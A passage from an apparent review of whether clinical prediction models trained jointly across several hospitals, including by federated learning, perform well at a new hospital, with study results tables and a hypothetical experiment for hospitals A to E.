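| A federated model it helped train, averaged with its own | 0.47 (0.43–0.52) |

A hospital that stayed out of the training but combined its own model with the federated one did almost as well as a hospital that joined. This is encouraging for hospital E, which could train a small model on its own records and average the two models' predictions. Models trained at a single hospital performed poorly at new hospitals, and the federated model ranked above both these models and an ensemble of them. But each federated model in the first two rows was trained at only two hospitals, the intervals overlap, and the team had no pooled model for comparison.

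*Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* (2024) comes closest to answering all three questions with the same patients. Its models predicted death within 30 days of heart valve replacement through a blood vessel, using data on 16,661 operations from all 16 Dutch hospitals that perform them. On held-out patients at the training hospitals, AUROC was 0.68 for the pooled model, 0.67 for the federated model and 0.65 for the single-hospital models. When the researchers left each hospital out in turn, the pooled and federated models both averaged 0.68.

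An average hospital would therefore have done at least as well with a model trained on data from the other 15 as with its own. The single-hospital models had little training data, since 16,661 operations with a death rate of 3.4% come to about 35 deaths per hospital. But the pooled and federated models were each poorly calibrated at 7 of the 16 hospitals left out. The Dutch hospitals also share a health system and a national registry with common definitions, so each was a fairly easy test of how a model performs at a new hospital.

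In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025) used ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. For each centre, they trained a model on images from the other 19 and tested it on the one left out. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. The models scored 83.5%, expert examiners 79.5% and less experienced examiners 74.1%.

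This is good evidence that a jointly trained model can work at a new hospital, but it does not show whether joint training was the reason, because the study compared the models with doctors, not with single-centre models. Such evidence is unusual in this field. Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026), in *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, cite a review of ultrasound AI for pelvic cancers that judged 95% of studies to be at high risk of bias and found external validation in only five studies.

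In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of joint and single-source models at new hospitals. They converted 334,812 intensive-care stays from four datasets to a common format, then predicted death, kidney injury and sepsis. One dataset was Dutch, one was Swiss, one came from a single Boston hospital and one came from 208 hospitals across the United States.

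Models trained on one dataset lost up to about 0.2 in AUROC when tested on another. The largest loss was for a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch data and tested on the 208 American hospitals. Models trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth did roughly as well as the best of the three single-source models, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This matters because Hospital E can't know in advance whether A's model or B's would suit it best, and a wrong guess could mean much worse predictions.

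It did not match training on local data. The next table gives AUROCs for the datasets where a locally trained model did best and worst on each outcome:

| Outcome | Tested on | Trained on the other three | Trained on the same dataset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Swiss | 0.791 | 0.842 | 0.051 |
| Death | Boston | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.028 |
| Kidney injury | Dutch | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.029 |
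| Kidney injury | Swiss | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.143 |
| Sepsis | 208 US hospitals | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.030 |
| Sepsis | Boston | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.029 |

Four of the six losses are close to 0.03, and one is very large. The joint models also often overestimated risk. Five training methods designed to make models transfer better did not consistently improve on ordinary training. One of them raised the Swiss kidney-injury score from 0.683 to 0.754 but did worse than ordinary training on that outcome everywhere else.

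The last column requires a model trained at the new hospital, and few studies train one. Without that local model's score, poor transfer can look good. A sepsis model from the 208 hospitals scored about 0.77 in Boston, well below the score of about 0.82 for a model trained there. The imported model had seemed to transfer perfectly because it scored about 0.75 at the hospitals where it was trained. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend always reporting the local model's score.

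For the same reason, hospital E can't compare scores published in different papers. A 2026 meta-analysis of models that predict death in intensive care, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, found higher AUROCs in single-centre studies than in multi-centre ones. It suggests that single-centre studies had more uniform patients and usually tested their models in-house.

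Hospital size may explain why the Dutch heart-valve study and the intensive-care study seem to disagree about whether a local model is better than an imported one. Every intensive-care dataset had more than 20,000 stays, enough for a model to learn the local population well. The heart-valve hospitals had about 1,000 records each, and a model can't learn the local population well from 35 deaths, so data from other hospitals helps more. Hospital E, with 12,000 admissions and 240 complications in two years, falls between the two and would have to test both local and imported models.

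### When joint training failed

Some models trained on data from many hospitals have still performed poorly at a new one. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will soon need intensive care. The models were trained on a database covering many institutions and had performed very well on other patients from such a database. Their performance fell substantially at one hospital outside it. The researchers then trained new models on that hospital's records, using the same method and variables, and these performed very well.

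The outcome probably explains this, because whether a child moves to intensive care depends on free beds, nurses and local rules as well as on how sick the child is. Training on data from more hospitals would not have taught the models this hospital's rules. Death or a laboratory value means much the same everywhere, so predictions of the complication in A to D, which is defined by a blood test, should transfer better than predictions of what doctors will do.

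Models can also transfer between two hospitals in only one direction. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* studied patients on continuous dialysis at two Los Angeles hospitals. A model trained at UCLA scored 0.835 there and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai on a similar number of patients did better at UCLA than at Cedars-Sinai. Neither the number of patients nor the distance between the hospitals can explain this difference.

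Adding hospitals to the training data can even worsen a model's performance at new hospitals. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2026) examined models that learn general features from heart tracings before being trained for a diagnosis. In contrastive learning, the model learns to tell one tracing from the others in the same batch. Combining data from groups of patients in different places improved performance on those groups but reduced it on new ones.

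A likely reason is that a model can tell tracings from different hospitals apart by the hospitals' equipment, much as the pneumonia model recognised X-rays from Mount Sinai. It can then do the task while learning less about hearts. The researchers reduced the problem by filling each batch with tracings from a single source, so that the equipment no longer helped to tell them apart.

RACOON had trouble with labels. Three of its six hospitals corrected outlines drawn by a program instead of drawing their own, and their outlines contained more separate fragments. Increasing the number of hospitals from three to six did not reliably improve the model. Bujotzek and colleagues conclude that adding hospitals at random can make a model worse.

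### Separating the possible causes

A joint model can outperform a single-hospital model for at least four reasons. It may have been trained on more patients, more varied patients or better labels, or the single-hospital model may have been weak. Most studies change several of these factors at once.

Hospitals A to D could separate the first two with four training runs. Suppose all four take part and use the laboratory definition of the complication. B, C and D together have exactly as many admissions as A, which makes the comparison easy. The AUROCs are invented:

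| Training records | Complications | AUROC at E |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 from A | 800 | 0.76 |
| 40,000 from B, C and D | 800 | 0.78 |
| 40,000 from A to D, half of each hospital's records | 800 | 0.79 |
| All 80,000 from A to D | 1,600 | 0.80 |

The mixed model scores 0.03 higher than A's model with the same number of patients, so size can't be the cause. Doubling the patients while keeping the same mix adds only 0.01. The second row shows the result for B, C and D without A, because A might simply be unlike E. If that score had been 0.82, the mixed model's lead would be due mostly to containing less of A's data, and little to variety. The mixed model instead beats the models trained on each of the two groups it draws from, as expected if variety helps.

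The hospitals should repeat the random halving several times and spend equal effort on tuning each model. Each hospital can train on half of its own records, so no records need to move. The number of cases at E limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 240 complications, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.035. Testing two models on the same patients narrows the margin on their difference to roughly 0.02, if the models mostly rank patients alike. E could therefore detect the gain of 0.03 but not the gain of 0.01. The result would apply only to E, so a general claim needs many hospitals like it.

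Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023), in *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, ran a smaller version of this experiment. They predicted whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, would be positive. One model trained on 6,000 patients from VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam. The others trained on 3,000 of those and 3,000 from a second hospital:

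| Tested at | VU alone | VU and a second hospital | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston (27,706 patients) | 0.739 | 0.756 (with Zaans) | 0.017 (0.011 to 0.024) |
| Zaans, near Amsterdam (5,961 patients) | 0.742 | 0.752 (with Boston) | 0.010 (−0.002 to 0.023) |

The first gain is too large to be chance, but the second could be. Both are small compared with the losses of up to 0.2 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found. The mixed model was also worse calibrated in Boston, where it overestimated the risk of the few patients it rated as high-risk. Schinkel and colleagues did not train a model on Zaans alone, which would have been the equivalent of the table's second row, so Zaans patients may just resemble Boston's more than VU's do.

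The intensive-care study is another reason to be cautious about crediting the variety of training hospitals. Models from the single Boston hospital and from the 208 American hospitals both tended to transfer better than the European ones, and they transferred especially well to each other's hospitals. If variety were the main cause, the Boston model should have done much worse than the one from 208 hospitals. Similarity between the training patients and the new hospital's patients seems to matter at least as much. Variety may help mainly by making it more likely that some training patients resemble those at the new hospital.

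The hospitals could measure the effect of labels by training two models on the same patients from C, changing only the labels. One model would use C's billing codes and the other its laboratory results, and both would be tested at E against laboratory results. RACOON's experience suggests that labels matter, but its two groups of hospitals also differed in their scanners and patients, so the size of the labels' effect can't be determined from the study.

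A study of Covid deaths in Brazil shows how much the opponent matters. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, compared federated and single-hospital models for 17,022 patients at 21 hospitals:

| Type of model | Average gain in AUROC from federation |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.002 |
| Random forest (many small decision trees) | 0.053 |
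| Neural network | 0.060 |

The patients and hospitals were the same in every row. Neural networks need many examples, and the smallest hospital had only 86 patients, so a neural network trained there was bound to perform poorly. Logistic regression works much better with little data, so federation improved it hardly at all. The large, statistically significant gains came mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. If a team reports only the neural network's gain, that gain may reflect a bad choice of local model. Hospital D should compare the joint model with the best model it could build alone, which may be a simple one.

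### How few of the studies are real

Many studies of federated learning only simulate separate hospitals, as CODA's did. Several reviews have counted the exceptions:

| Review | Studies counted | Real deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues, 2024 | 612 | About 32 (5.2%) |
| Li and colleagues | 107 | 10 (9.3%) |
| Pitsik and colleagues, 2026 | 772 | 25 (3.2%) |

Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026) give the newest count in *Federated learning in healthcare*, based on a search of PubMed, a database of medical research. They count more studies than the 2024 review but fewer deployments. This must reflect different searches and definitions, since hospitals can't undo a deployment, so the three percentages don't show a trend. In an older review, *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data*, Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues (2022) excluded simulations.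 They found 13 studies up to October 2020 and judged six of them to be at high risk of bias.

Pitsik and colleagues report that the real deployments generally came close to the accuracy of pooled training. But hospitals that complete a deployment have probably prepared their records better than most, and projects that fail because of bad data or a lack of staff rarely lead to a paper. The published results may therefore be better than a typical group of hospitals would get.

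The shortage matters most for judging whether federation reduces accuracy in practice. It matters less for hospital E's question of whether training on patients from several hospitals produces a better model for another hospital. That depends on the patients, and researchers can study it with pooled records, as Rockenschaub and colleagues did.

### Whether governance affects the result

No published study seems to have tested whether the way hospitals govern a collaboration changes how well its model works at new hospitals. Eden's review found that research on governance is scarce. Zhang and colleagues showed in a simulation with 25 blood-donation centres that a platform with strict permissions could match pooled training, but they did not compare strict permissions with loose ones.

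RACOON offers the closest thing to evidence that governance affects a model's performance. Bujotzek and colleagues blame part of their model's poor performance on an incomplete data specification, which let radiologists at different hospitals label scans in different ways. The organisers were responsible for writing that specification, so how they ran the project may have affected the model. But this is Bujotzek and colleagues' interpretation of a single project, made after the event. It also suggests that governance affects accuracy through the data, so a rule helps if it leads to better labels or a better choice of hospitals and may otherwise make no difference.

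Researchers could test some rules without setting up a new collaboration. To study rules for admitting hospitals, they could take records from 20 hospitals and train one model on data from all that volunteer and another on data only from those whose labels pass a check. They would then test both models at hospitals that contributed no training data. Both models should train on the same number of patients, so that the effect of the rule isn't confused with the effect of having more data.

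Rules about when to stop training are even easier to study. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (2025) trained a model at three real sites for 50 rounds and found that more rounds improved it at some sites and worsened it at others. If the university saves the weights from every round, it can choose one version by A's score alone and another by the average score at A, B and C, then send both to E. The test would require E to make one extra pass over its records.
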